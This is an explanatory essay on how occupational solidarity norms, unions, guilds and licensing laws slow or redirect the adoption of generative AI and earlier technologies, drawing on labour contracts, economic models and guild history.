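# Occupational solidarity and the speed of AI adoption

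## What are occupational solidarity norms, and what can they do to a new technology?

An occupational solidarity norm is a shared expectation in a trade that members will not use, or will limit, a technology that threatens the trade's work or pay. Such norms address cases where a tool helps each worker who adopts it but hurts the trade once everyone has it. Guilds, unions and professional associations have at times tried to hold their members back from such tools, and the arrival of generative AI in writing, illustration and medicine has reopened the question of how much difference such efforts make.

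Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 13 of those 21 also thought it was replacing freelance work. One man, who had left graphic design for academic writing, described an unwritten rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. AI can now produce a logo in minutes, so anyone who used it could undercut the others and still profit. The rule broke down, and logos now sell for one to three dollars. The man blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so the interviews show that users gained and prices fell, but they don't establish that one caused the other.

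The logo rule concerned a price rather than the tool, so it was not a solidarity norm in the strict sense. Like such a norm, it asked workers to give up a private gain for the sake of colleagues, and both are fragile if nobody can punish a worker who refuses. Nothing in Hasan's account suggests that anybody could punish a worker for breaking the logo rule.

Guilds, unions and licensing laws can supply the enforcement that informal norms lack. A guild is an association of people with common characteristics and aims, and most historical guilds, as Ogilvie explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, consisted of people in the same occupation. A union represents employees in dealings with their employers. It does this mainly through collective bargaining, negotiating one contract for a whole group of workers, usually with the threat of a strike if talks fail. Licensing laws allow only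 qualified members of an occupation to perform or sign off certain work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation*, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence in 2025, but the share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 9.8% in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Most doctors therefore have a legal means of enforcement that most illustrators lack.

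### How a trade resists, and who enforces it

The simplest way for workers to resist a new tool is to refuse to use it. The visual artists who took part in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to abstain from generative AI as a strategy of resistance. Refusal also comes in degrees, and *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) lists reduced use and "dysfunctional use" alongside non-use. A private refusal is weak because only the worker enforces it. Some of the artists' employers and clients did not want AI either, but when they did, the artists came under pressure and some had to use it against their wishes.

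Writing limits on a technology into a contract moves the decision about using it from the worker to the union. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 and then negotiated a six-year contract. Nearly 99% of voting members approved it, according to the union's notice, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction". They also need the union's agreement to any new technology, and if the two sides cannot agree, an outside arbitrator makes a binding decision. An employer in breach could owe $10,000 a day, as FreightWaves reported in *ILA sends longshore contract to rank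 and file for approval*.

Contract limits on AI depend on a union noticing breaches and pursuing them. Journalists at the US news organisation Politico filed complaints in August 2024 over two AI products that management had launched without the 60 days' notice their contract required. An arbitrator ruled for the journalists in November 2025, and management later agreed to shut down both products, according to the union's own account, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (NewsGuild, 2026). Most unions still lack such clauses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a European study in which 20% of service-sector unions reported a collective agreement that addressed AI, while 42% were in talks or negotiations.

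A law can bind people outside the trade, which a union contract generally cannot. Medieval and early modern guilds relied on this. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes a bargain in which political elites gave guilds exclusive legal privileges, support and enforcement in return for a share of the profits. A similar modern law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) investigates violations and can impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers collaborated on the law, and IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*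 (2025) presents it as protection for both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. The department had a real safety concern, citing a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. It is hard to tell from the record how much of the law is due to the profession and how much to fear of harm.

Colleagues can enforce a norm through shaming without any office or statute. Peer stigma is the loss of standing a worker suffers, or expects to suffer, among colleagues for using a technology. Coral Hart, a romance novelist, produced more than 200 novels in a year with Anthropic's Claude and published them under pen names. Landymore, in *"Novelist" Boasts That Using AI She Can Churn Out a New Book*, reports that she hides her AI use because of the stigma. The stigma evidently did not stop her from using AI, so a survey that relied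 on open admission would undercount writers like her.

Peer stigma differs from a competence penalty, in which others think less of a worker's ability or diligence after seeing the worker use AI. In the field experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online labour marketplace relied less on AI when an HR evaluator could see them using it. They feared looking unsure of their own judgement and were not trying to protect their trade.

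### What resistance does to the spread of a technology

Adoption is a worker's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an occupation or economy over time. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, point out that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and waiting. Much of the cost of adopting, such as training, comes at the start and cannot be recovered. A firm unsure of the benefits therefore has good reason to wait, even if its workers raise no objection.

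The share of potential users who have adopted a technology typically follows an S-curve over time, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. Hall and Khan give two explanations. In one, potential users place different values on the technology, most of them near the middle of the range, and each adopts once the price falls below that value. In the other, people learn of the technology from users they know, so each new user speeds up adoption until few non-users remain. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found very similar S-curves across 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, cautions that the S-curve is an empirical regularity and does not explain why a technology spreads.

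Resistance can delay the start of adoption, slow its spread, or lower the final share it reaches, and the dockworkers' contract has rules that ought to produce each effect. New equipment must first go through local negotiations and a 30-day demonstration, which postpones adoption at any given terminal. Approval at one terminal does not carry over to the next, even within the same port, so every terminal has to repeat the process, which slows the spread. The contract also bans full automation, which caps the share of fully automated terminals at zero, however cheap they become.

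While adoption is still low, it is hard to tell whether it has been delayed or has reached a ceiling. The dock contract, for example, runs until 30 September 2030, and if the union fails to renew the ban, today's apparent ceiling will turn out to have been a delay. Tankwa considers overconfident curve fitting especially likely for technologies in their formative phase, and most occupational uses of generative AI are young enough for that caution to apply.

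Resistance may also redirect a technology to other tasks, firms or places. The Illinois law bars AI from therapeutic conversations but permits it for scheduling, billing and, under a licensed professional's responsibility, maintaining therapy notes. On the docks, FreightWaves reports, the ILA contract forbids remote control of the cranes that unload ships but allows it for certain gantry cranes if a worker oversees the complete handling process. That gives employers a reason to invest in those gantry cranes. In the United States, fully autonomous cranes operate only on the West Coast, under an agreement with a different union. We can't conclude from their location alone that the ILA pushed them there, but an estimate for one coast or one occupation can miss technology that has gone elsewhere.

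### Other reasons for slow adoption

Social friction is any slowing of adoption caused by people's norms, organisations or politics rather than by the technology's cost or quality. Solidarity is one source of it, but much slow adoption involves no social friction. The simplest other explanation is a small capability gap, meaning that the new technology is not much better or cheaper than the workers or tools it would replace. Early versions of most inventions perform poorly, and makers of the older technology often improve it in response. Reorganisation can also take longer than invention. Hall and Khan note that factories were slow to adopt electric power because owners had to rearrange the whole plant before it paid off.

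A lack of steady customers can also slow adoption. In one study that Hall and Khan review, American car-parts suppliers stood to gain a great deal from computer-controlled machine tools, but fewer than half of those without a stable customer base adopted them. Liability can hold back even a worker who feels no loyalty to colleagues. The Illinois law, for example, leaves the licensed therapist fully responsible for whatever the permitted software produces.

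Workers can also block a technology for reasons that have little to do with loyalty to their trade. Marketplace (2014) reported that economists gave football makers in Pakistan a new cutting die that reduced wasted material, but 15 months later only six of the town's 135 firms had adopted it. One cutter said he had told the owner that it would not work. The cutters had a financial reason to resist, since they earned piece rates, the die slowed them down at first, and the savings went to the owner. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues then offered workers a payment, small by the firm's standards, for demonstrating the die competently in front of the owner, and adoption rose significantly. Individual payments should be much less effective against a norm based on loyalty to other cutters.

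Several of these causes can operate in one occupation at the same time. Hart found the AI-written sex scenes "rushed and mechanical", which is a complaint about capability. Readers are another obstacle. The publisher Elizabeth Ann West says in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," which suggests that buyers object to the label more than to the text. Fellow novelists are a third obstacle, since some think a flood of machine-written books threatens everyone's living. Even so, about a third of more than 1,200 authors surveyed by the book-promotion company BookBub used generative AI for plotting, outlining or writing, most of them without telling readers. Better models will weaken the complaint about sex scenes but may do nothing about the other two obstacles, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the remaining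 gap each of the three explains.

The Politico dispute also had more than one cause. The contract gave the journalists grounds to complain, and the arbitrator found that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A more accurate product might have led to a different remedy, although management would still have had to notify the union and bargain with it.

### Slowing a technology and keeping the jobs

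Automation means machines doing tasks that people did. It doesn't always remove the job, so a union can protect its members without holding back the machine. The dockworkers' contract bans full automation, but it also protects members by requiring one added job for every semi-automated crane, including cranes already in place. Fortune (2025), citing a source familiar with the talks, reported that the deal gave ports more leeway to introduce new technology than they had before. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has, according to Labor Notes. In New Jersey the new jobs will be in maintaining the equipment, and the cranes will still need less labour in total than conventional ones would. The staffing rule makes each crane less profitable, which could slow purchases somewhat, but far less than a ban would.

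The ILA had struck a bargain of this sort before. Since 1960 it has collected a royalty on container cargo to offset the work lost to containers, and containerization went ahead. Recent AI clauses often follow the same pattern. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, reproduced in the AI toolkit of AFT (2026), a US teachers' union, rules out layoffs that result directly from generative AI but leaves the tools available. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) reports that seven booksellers in Washington, D.C. won a clause that allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace them. Counting every such clause as a drag on adoption would overstate the resistance.

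Unions also differ in how much they want to resist. In a 1984 British survey (summarised in *When Are Unions Luddites?*, 1994), 6% of union representatives at 775 plants were strongly resistant to technical change, 27% were slightly resistant, and the other two-thirds were in favour. Parker's *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (2022) contrasts Rotterdam dockworkers, who struck against automation, with Las Vegas resort workers, who had authorised a strike but settled for retraining and advance notice.

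Conversely, workers may avoid a technology and still lose income to it. When one freelancer Hasan interviewed quoted a price for a design, she would hear the client answer, "I can do this with AI, too." The client did not have to use AI to get the lower price, and refusing to use it would not have protected the freelancer.

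## Under what conditions can workers hold a technology back?

One worker's refusal doesn't stop clients or employers from using a technology, so a trade that wants to hold it back has to make adoption harder or riskier for everyone who might otherwise adopt it. The trade can persuade the state to regulate the technology, or its members can punish colleagues who use it. Economists have modelled both methods, as well as how resistance can backfire when workers gain power and their employers have more reason to buy machines.

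### Buying protection from the state

Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, model how the producer of an old technology can pay politicians to hinder a new one. In the first of the model's three periods, only the old technology exists, and its producer can offer the legislature money for a regulation that will make the new technology more expensive to produce. The new technology arrives in the second period and is subject to the regulation if the legislature took the money. By the third period, its makers have learned to produce it more cheaply.

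Firms buy whichever technology earns them more, which depends on four quantities:

- *d* is the output a firm gets from the new technology relative to the old, for the same number of units. A technology 15% better has d = 1.15. This is the capability gap.
- *a* is the cost of making one unit of either technology when the new one arrives.
- *t* is the extra cost that regulation adds to each unit of the new technology.
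- *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish as a firm uses more units. At α = 0.5, a firm needs four times as many units to double its output.

The two producers compete on price. The old technology's producer can cut its price as far as a, but the new technology's producer can't go below a + t. The new technology therefore spreads as soon as it arrives, regulation or not, if

$$d\left(\frac{a}{a+t}\right)^{\alpha} \ge 1$$

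Suppose a = 1, t = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so that regulation raises the cost of the new technology by half. The term after d is then the square root of two-thirds, about 0.82, and d has to be at least 1.22. If the new technology is 15% better than the old one, the product is 0.94 and firms stay with the old one. If it is 30% better, the product is 1.06 and it spreads at once. Under harsher rules, the new technology has to be better still. If regulation quadrupled the cost, it would have to be twice as good as the old one.

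A technology below the threshold still spreads immediately if nobody can afford to buy the regulation. In the model, a legislator gets a benefit b from each period in office. Passing the regulation reduces the legislator's payoff by S, for the trouble of getting round courts and other checks. In a democracy, it also makes re-election less likely, which reduces the value of the two remaining periods from 2b to 2bβ, where β is less than 1. The old producer must therefore pay the legislator at least 2b(1 − β) + S, but it will pay no more than its period-2 profit, since it loses the market in period 3 anyway.

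The old producer's profit, which funds the lobbying, falls as the capability gap grows, because the producer has to cut its price to keep its customers. With the numbers above, the profit is about 0.056 units of output if the new technology is no better than the old, 0.026 if it is 15% better, and less than 0.01 if it is 20% better. The money for lobbying runs low well before the new technology reaches the threshold of 1.22.

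Competition among the old producers also makes it harder for them to hold a technology back, since sellers who undercut each other have no surplus to spend on politicians. Comin and Hobijn apply this argument to firms, but it should hold for workers too. A dockworkers' union can finance a political campaign from its members' dues, while thousands of freelance designers bidding against each other would struggle to.

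The delay always ends in this model because Comin and Hobijn assume that the new technology becomes cheap enough by period 3 to win even under regulation. For the technology that is 15% better, the cost has to drop from 1 to below about 0.82. They defend the assumption by arguing that political barriers have not, in practice, stopped new technologies forever. The model can therefore explain a delay, but it is not evidence against a permanent ceiling on adoption.

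The producer of the new technology might also pay the producer of the old one not to lobby. Comin and Hobijn think such a contract would be hard to enforce, though the dockworkers' container royalty comes close to one.

### Testing the model on two centuries of technology

Lobbying is very hard to measure directly, so Comin and Hobijn looked for the pattern it should leave. Where lobbyists can easily buy politicians' support, a technology that is only slightly better than its predecessor should spread slowly, but one that is far better should spread as fast as it would anywhere else. They looked for this pattern in data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001.

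They sorted the technologies by how far each had outperformed its predecessor within about 30 years of its invention. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they counted it as having no close rival. They counted the older mule spindle as a close rival to the ring spindle, because new ring spindles still ran slightly slower than mules in 1914. Rail freight had a close rival only in countries with canals.

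They then scored each country on how democratic it was, whether the military ran it, how effective its courts were, and how freely its legislature could act. Their regressions controlled for income, schooling, electricity production, and the pattern of diffusion that each technology followed across all the countries. All four features of government had the predicted effect. Military rule, for example, lowered the use of technologies with close rivals by 1.00 more than it lowered the use of the others. Use is measured on a logarithmic scale for 14 of the 20 technologies, and on that scale a difference of 1.00 is a shortfall of about 63%.

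Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbies account for 50% of the observed variation in the spread of technologies with close rivals, which is probably too high. Adding the lobbying terms to their regression raised the share of variation it explained only from 0.23 to 0.24. Some of the estimated effects also nearly cancel out. Each point on the democracy score lowered the use of technologies without close rivals by 0.11 and raised the use of those with close rivals by 0.13 relative to the others, so the net gain for technologies with close rivals was only 0.02. The model also doesn't explain why democracies would be slower to adopt technologies that nobody opposes.

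The results held up in several checks, including controlling for country size and using institutions from five years earlier. They weakened when Comin and Hobijn gave each country its own baseline for each of the two groups of technologies. The estimates for democracy and military rule then fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for legislative freedom held up. The 2009 journal version still concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption.

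Railways in nineteenth-century China, which was not among the 23 countries, show how the mechanism might work. Owners of river junks and officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal had an interest in keeping railways out. Officials refused permits or kept the lines off good terrain, and opponents blew up bridges. By the end of the century China had 829 km of track. Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area and no navigable rivers to support a rival trade, had 13 times as much. These figures are not adjusted for income, so lobbying may account for only part of the gap.

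The evidence concerns producers, such as owners of sailing junks, so it offers only weak support for claims about norms among workers. The data include no measure of union strength, licensing or peer pressure. Every technology in the sample eventually spread widely, so the sample excludes any that opponents stopped for good.

### When colleagues enforce the norm

Peer pressure is not enforced by law. Akerlof (1980), in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, found that a custom can survive even if each person would earn more by breaking it, provided that those who break it lose their reputation. Otherwise, a few people with unusual tastes would break the custom for the money, their example would make the offence seem less serious, and more people would follow until the custom disappeared. Such models have more than one equilibrium, so two similar trades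 with the same tool could settle into opposite habits. *The Free Rider Problem and a Social Custom Model* extends the idea to trade unions, on the grounds that peer pressure can work across whole communities as well as in small groups.

A simple model in the same spirit shows how this might work for a new tool. A worker adopts the tool if

gain > penalty × chance of being seen × share of colleagues who abstain

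The share of abstainers matters because people who use the tool are unlikely to punish others for it. Suppose the gain is 4, the penalty is 10, and colleagues always notice. If everyone else abstains, a worker who adopts loses 10 to gain 4, so nobody adopts. If 60% of the trade has adopted, the remaining 40% impose a penalty of 4, which cancels the gain. Above 60%, the remaining abstainers would do better to adopt and the norm collapses, while below 60%, adopters would do better to give up the tool and the norm recovers.

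A trade can therefore go from almost no adoption to almost full adoption without any change in the tool. An influx of newcomers who don't care what colleagues think could be enough to cause this. A better tool also makes the norm easier to break. If the gain rises from 4 to 6, the tipping point falls from 60% to 40%, and once the gain exceeds 10, the norm can't hold.

Differences in how much workers gain from adopting also weaken a norm, as Akerlof's account of erosion would suggest. Suppose gains are spread evenly from 0 to 12. The average is 6, and if every worker gained exactly 6, the norm would hold as long as fewer than 40% had adopted. But the sixth of workers who gain more than 10 will adopt even if everyone else abstains. That lowers the penalty to about 8.3, so everyone who gains more than that adopts too, bringing the total to 31% of the trade. The penalty keeps falling until everybody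 has adopted.

The chance of being seen matters just as much. If colleagues notice only 30% of the time, the expected penalty is at most 3, less than the gain of 4, so everyone adopts in secret. The norm then affects only what people admit. Because little of this use is visible, each worker may keep believing that the others abstain, and so have a reason to keep hiding their own use. With these numbers, a norm needs at least a 40% chance of detection to deter anyone. Writers can hide their use of a chatbot more easily than a port can hide a crane, and some novelists already do.

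Workers can also break a norm partially, for example by letting AI check a translation but not write it. In Akerlof's original model, the sanction jumped abruptly as the violation grew. Romer (1984), in *The Theory of Social Custom*, showed that customs can persist even when the sanction rises smoothly with the violation.

### Which unions want to resist

A union with the power to block a technology may not want to. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, argue that this depends largely on the elasticity of labour demand, which is how much more labour employers buy when it gets cheaper. If a tool lets each worker do 10% more and wages stay fixed, labour costs about 9% less per unit of work. With an elasticity of 2, employers buy 21% more work and need 10% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.3, they buy only 3% more work and need about 6% fewer workers.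 Dowrick and Spencer cite a review in which six of eight estimates for whole industries were below 0.5, so a union that spans an industry would probably see job losses.

A union confined to one firm in a competitive industry has less to fear from new technology, because the technology can help the firm take customers from its rivals. Craft unions, which organise a single occupation, are more likely to resist. A union could in principle accept fewer jobs in exchange for higher pay, but employers often can't commit to the wages they will pay once the machines are in place.

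Parker reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who belongs to the union. In a union of many occupations, the workers whose tasks a machine takes over are often a minority, and the others may gain if the employer becomes more profitable. Leaders who need to keep most members happy will tend to accept the machine. In a union of one occupation, nearly all members face the same threat. This would explain why Rotterdam's dockworkers struck and the Las Vegas union, whose members include bartenders, porters and housekeepers, did not.

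### How resistance can speed up automation

Workers who win higher pay without gaining control over the technology can hasten their own replacement. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union bargaining, licensing, norms, or employers paying extra to motivate staff. For example, if a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere and a machine can do the same work for $24, a firm paying $20 will keep the worker. If a union contract raises the wage to $27, the firm will buy the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that if new machines suit high-rent and low-rent tasks equally well, the tasks that firms automate will have higher rents than average.

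"Automation and Rent Dissipation" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that automation in the US between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere. It also estimates that losing these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation, because the displaced workers moved to jobs where their labour added less value. These estimates cover pay premiums from every source, so they do not show how much automation was a response to unions or licences.

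The threat of a strike gives firms another reason to automate. Once a firm has built a plant, it may not be able to recover its money if the workers walk out, so workers can demand more. Economists call this hold-up. In the model in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022), the wage depends on how much of its investment the firm would lose. Suppose a plant costs 60 and produces goods worth 100, and workers can claim half of what is at stake. If the firm could resell the plant for its full cost, only 40 would be at stake, and workers and the firm would get 20 each. If the plant had no resale value, the whole 100 would be at stake. Workers would get 50, and the firm would lose 10 after paying for the plant. A firm that foresees this will avoid building the plant or build one that needs few workers.

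Strong labour institutions should therefore raise investment in robots and lower investment in equipment that needs people to run it. Presidente finds this pattern in data on 53 countries from 1993 to 2013, and the link with robots is strongest in industries where firms can recover little of their investment. But the data are industry-level, and Presidente does not claim to show causation. Some countries also don't fit the pattern well. Carmakers in France and Japan both used roughly 100 robots per thousand employees, but union agreements covered almost all French workers and fewer than 20% of Japanese ones.

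Higher pay and the threat of strikes both make machines more attractive to employers, so a union that wants to keep jobs has to control the use of machines as well as wages, as the ILA does in its current contract. Where unions lacked such control, employers have sometimes responded to strikes by ordering machines.

### What a trade needs in order to succeed

A trade first has to control who can enter it. Newcomers who owe nothing to their colleagues can push a norm past its tipping point, which is what the Bangladeshi designer thought had happened to the five-dollar logo. Full control of entry could have very large effects. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) models an economy where one coalition in each industry is the only seller of its services to all firms that use a particular production process. In the model, abolishing this arrangement could roughly triple output without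 extra inputs, whereas earlier studies had put the losses from monopoly at a few percent. The paper is about why poor countries stay poor, and its figure comes from a model, so it would be a poor guide to what a single occupation could achieve.

Controlling who can enter a trade is of little use if customers can buy the same thing from outsiders. A union can keep a machine out of one port, but shippers may be able to use another. Clients can generate their own logos whatever designers agree among themselves. *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change* (Lommerud, Meland and Straume, 2005) models two competing firms in different countries and finds that freer trade typically increases union opposition to new technology. Unions may therefore most want to resist when their customers can most easily buy elsewhere.

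The state can shut out outside suppliers, but a trade must first win legislators' support. In Comin and Hobijn's model this is easier where legislators don't fear voters or courts, which suggests that trades in democracies should find protection hard to get. A trade has a better chance if the public shares its worries, since a legislator then loses few votes by helping. This may be part of the reason therapists in Illinois got a law against AI therapy, while illustrators, whose customers face no obvious danger from a machine-made picture, have no similar law.

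Finally, the capability gap has to stay small, and workers have the least control over this condition. With the numbers used earlier, regulation held back any technology less than 22% better than the old one. A technology that started level with the old one and improved by 10% a year would pass that point in just over two years. At 50% a year, it would take six months.

An outright ban, like those in the Illinois law and the dockworkers' contract, amounts to an infinite t. It holds the technology back unless lawmakers or the union give it up or customers find a way around it.

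## Did guilds and unions slow earlier technologies?

Guilds imposed such bans for centuries, and manufacturers often escaped them by moving a short distance. Twentieth-century unions also struggled to keep machines out of an industry, but several were good at keeping their members employed alongside the machines. The fact that jobs lasted a long time is therefore weak evidence that the machines arrived late.

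### Guilds against new techniques

Many guild members believed there was a limited amount of work to share. Ogilvie quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who worried that a shoemaker with new tools might make 70 shoes a day where others made 20, and ruin a hundred or more of his colleagues. Guilds lobbied governments against new devices, forbade their members to use them, and boycotted goods and workers from places that did. Most European states also blocked imports of the cheap ribbons that producers in the Netherlands and Basel made on the ribbon frame, a loom that wove several ribbons at once.

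Other guild rules slowed innovation as a side effect. Guilds specified in detail how members must make a product, partly to catch unlicensed producers, which ruled out better methods as well as worse ones. Minimum prices stopped anyone with a cheaper process from undercutting other producers. By the eighteenth century, London's clockmakers' and spectacle-makers' companies had stopped regulating entry and production, and newcomers brought in methods from neighbouring trades. Ogilvie thinks this partly explains why England had the most advanced precision-instrument industry in Europe. In France, guilds in the same industry still fixed workshop sizes, prices and the division of labour.

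Her main evidence that guilds held back innovation overall comes from comparing places with strong guilds to places without them. By 1782, small guild-free enclaves in Normandy, one of the most industrialised French provinces, held 85% of the province's cotton manufacturing and all of its paper, glass and chemical production. The Dutch city of Leiden limited or banned textile guilds, and its manufacturers introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. English textile machinery reached the German-speaking lands first in the Rhineland and Saxony. The Rhineland consisted of many small territories, so an entrepreneur who met guild opposition in one could get a factory permit from the next. In Württemberg, government-protected guilds blocked innovations long into the nineteenth century.

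The Norman figure shows that guilds had a large effect on where people made cotton. It is weaker evidence of how long guilds delayed the new methods, since a manufacturer could pay to move to a nearby enclave instead of waiting for the guild to relent. Cotton makers may also have had other reasons to avoid the guild towns, such as cheaper labour elsewhere. In Württemberg the weavers' guilds regulated the villages too, so manufacturers had fewer places to go and the delay was longer.

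### The case that guilds spread techniques

Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds did more to spread techniques than to suppress them. He thought their main purpose was training. A master could lose an apprentice to a competitor before recovering the cost of teaching him, so guilds enforced apprenticeship contracts. Trained craftsmen then spread techniques as journeymen travelled for work, masters fled war and religious persecution, and rulers competed to attract them. After Antwerp fell in 1585, for example, craftsmen from Brabant took their skills to the Netherlands.

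Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollens rose by about 240% under guild control between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries. That is only about a third of a percent a year, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that guilds stopped technology from advancing. He also notes that less than 20% of English patents between 1660 and 1799 were for labour-saving inventions, while over 60% were for saving capital or improving quality. Craftsmen had little reason to object to most of these inventions.

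Guild members often disagreed about labour-saving machines. In seventeenth-century London, wholesalers and master weavers introduced ribbon looms that were up to eight times as productive as the hand loom, against fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen in the same guild. Small masters had more success opposing machines in recessions, because town councils feared unrest and didn't want unemployed craftsmen to leave, but they still needed the council's approval. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild, so a guild rule without official support would not have covered most of them.

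Epstein also found obstruction that historians had wrongly blamed on guilds. Italian importers pressed their clients to reject a new silk loom in seventeenth-century Lyon, which had no silk guild at the time. In 1728, French state inspectors destroyed new cloth-finishing machinery that artisans in Languedoc had devised. The Venetian authorities repeatedly stopped weavers, dyers and shipbuilders from cutting costs, because the city's merchants wanted to protect its reputation for quality. None of these cases involves workers protecting their jobs, so including them in a count of blocked inventions would overstate the role of occupational solidarity.

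Bans also tended to be local. The authorities in Danzig suppressed the ribbon loom around 1579, but an inventor patented it in Holland in 1604 and it reached London around 1614. Epstein concludes that when one guild refused a technology, another was likely to adopt it. The 25 years between the Danzig ban and the Dutch patent are only a rough measure of the delay, since nobody knows how fast the loom would otherwise have spread. Many governments kept blocking Dutch ribbons after Holland adopted the loom, so the delay was much longer in some countries.

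### How far the two sides disagree

In a later exchange, *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, Epstein (2008) accused Ogilvie of treating her case study, the worsted industry of Württemberg, as typical of Europe. He also thought she underestimated the role of guilds in England and the Low Countries, the two most dynamic economies of the period. If he was right, strong guilds were compatible with rapid innovation.

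Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that many English guilds had lost their economic powers in the sixteenth century, and that much of the Dutch textile industry had abolished its guilds after the 1560s. She rejected the idea that guilds opposed only harmful innovations, arguing that anyone who adopted a harmful innovation would go out of business without the guild having to intervene. Epstein had blamed the Württemberg weavers' resistance on conditions after 1650, but she pointed out that they had already opposed innovations in 1619–21. She also listed successful industries that had passed on their skills without guilds.

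Ogilvie returned to the subject in *The European Guilds* (2019), which drew on 706 observations about guilds and innovation. Schalk (2020) reviewed the book and found its chapter on innovation convincing but the book as a whole too one-sided. De Vries (2019), in another review, questioned whether a database that mixes events, rules and the claims of interested parties can settle how guilds behaved. He was also not convinced that weak guilds explain the faster growth of Britain and the Low Countries, because north-western Europe differed from the rest of the continent in many other ways.

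His objection also applies to some extent to the regional comparisons, since the Rhineland and Württemberg differed in more than their guilds. Still, Ogilvie's argument about labour-saving machines is stronger. Epstein accepts that small craftsmen had reason to oppose such machines and sometimes succeeded when the authorities backed them. Most of his evidence for the benefits of guilds concerns training and gradual improvement, which guilds could support while banning a particular loom.

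### Why guild resistance faded

Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, argue that guilds lost their power to block machines because markets grew. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 to install and saves 1 on each unit sold. If defeating the guild by lobbying, paying off its members or moving the workshop costs another 500, the owner gains only by selling more than 1,500 units. A larger market makes sales above that level more likely.

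- A firm that sells 800 units doesn't want the machine, so workers have no reason to organise against it.
- A firm that sells 1,200 units would gain 200 from the machine but can't afford the fight, so the guild keeps it out.
- A firm that sells 2,000 units would gain 1,000, which more than pays for the fight.

In the model, a larger market increases competition and reduces profit margins, so each firm has to sell more to cover its fixed costs. Firms therefore become big enough to defeat the guild. The model predicts that guilds should be most common in middle-sized markets.

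Desmet and Parente tested this on 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, using a city's population as a proxy for market size. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities without guilds averaged about 10,000 people, while cities with them averaged just over 35,000. By 1825, the cities without guilds were larger. In their regressions, the likelihood of having a guild first rises with population and then falls, as predicted.

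The pattern comes mostly from differences between cities and states rather than from changes within a given city as it grew. When Desmet and Parente controlled for fixed differences between cities, the downturn among the largest cities was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test, and only weakly. The data also record whether a guild existed, which is a loose proxy for whether it blocked anything.

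A more serious problem is that governments abolished 90% of the guilds whose cause of ending is known. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could do this only once guilds were weak and industry was strong. But France abolished its guilds in 1791 and then imposed the same reform on countries it occupied. In Padua, 32 of 46 guilds disappeared between 1805 and 1807, when Napoleon controlled the city. An army can abolish a strong guild as well as a weak one, so the timing of these abolitions is poor evidence that market growth ended the guilds.

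The English cloth trade supports the theory better. Workers in the west of England fiercely resisted the gig mill, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, and the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning. The region lost its leading position to the West Riding of Yorkshire, where no organised guilds opposed the machines. Resistance to the scribbling machine ended in 1795 during a trade boom. A boom makes machines more profitable, as the theory requires, but it also makes it easier for displaced workers to find other jobs, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed.

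### Machine breakers

Workers without a guild or a legal monopoly could still try to make machines dangerous to own. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into mills and workshops at night and smashed the machinery. Parliament had already rejected appeals from spinners, wool combers and cloth shearers to ban machines. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and the conflict ended six years after it began, as Desmet and Parente recount in an article for VoxEU.

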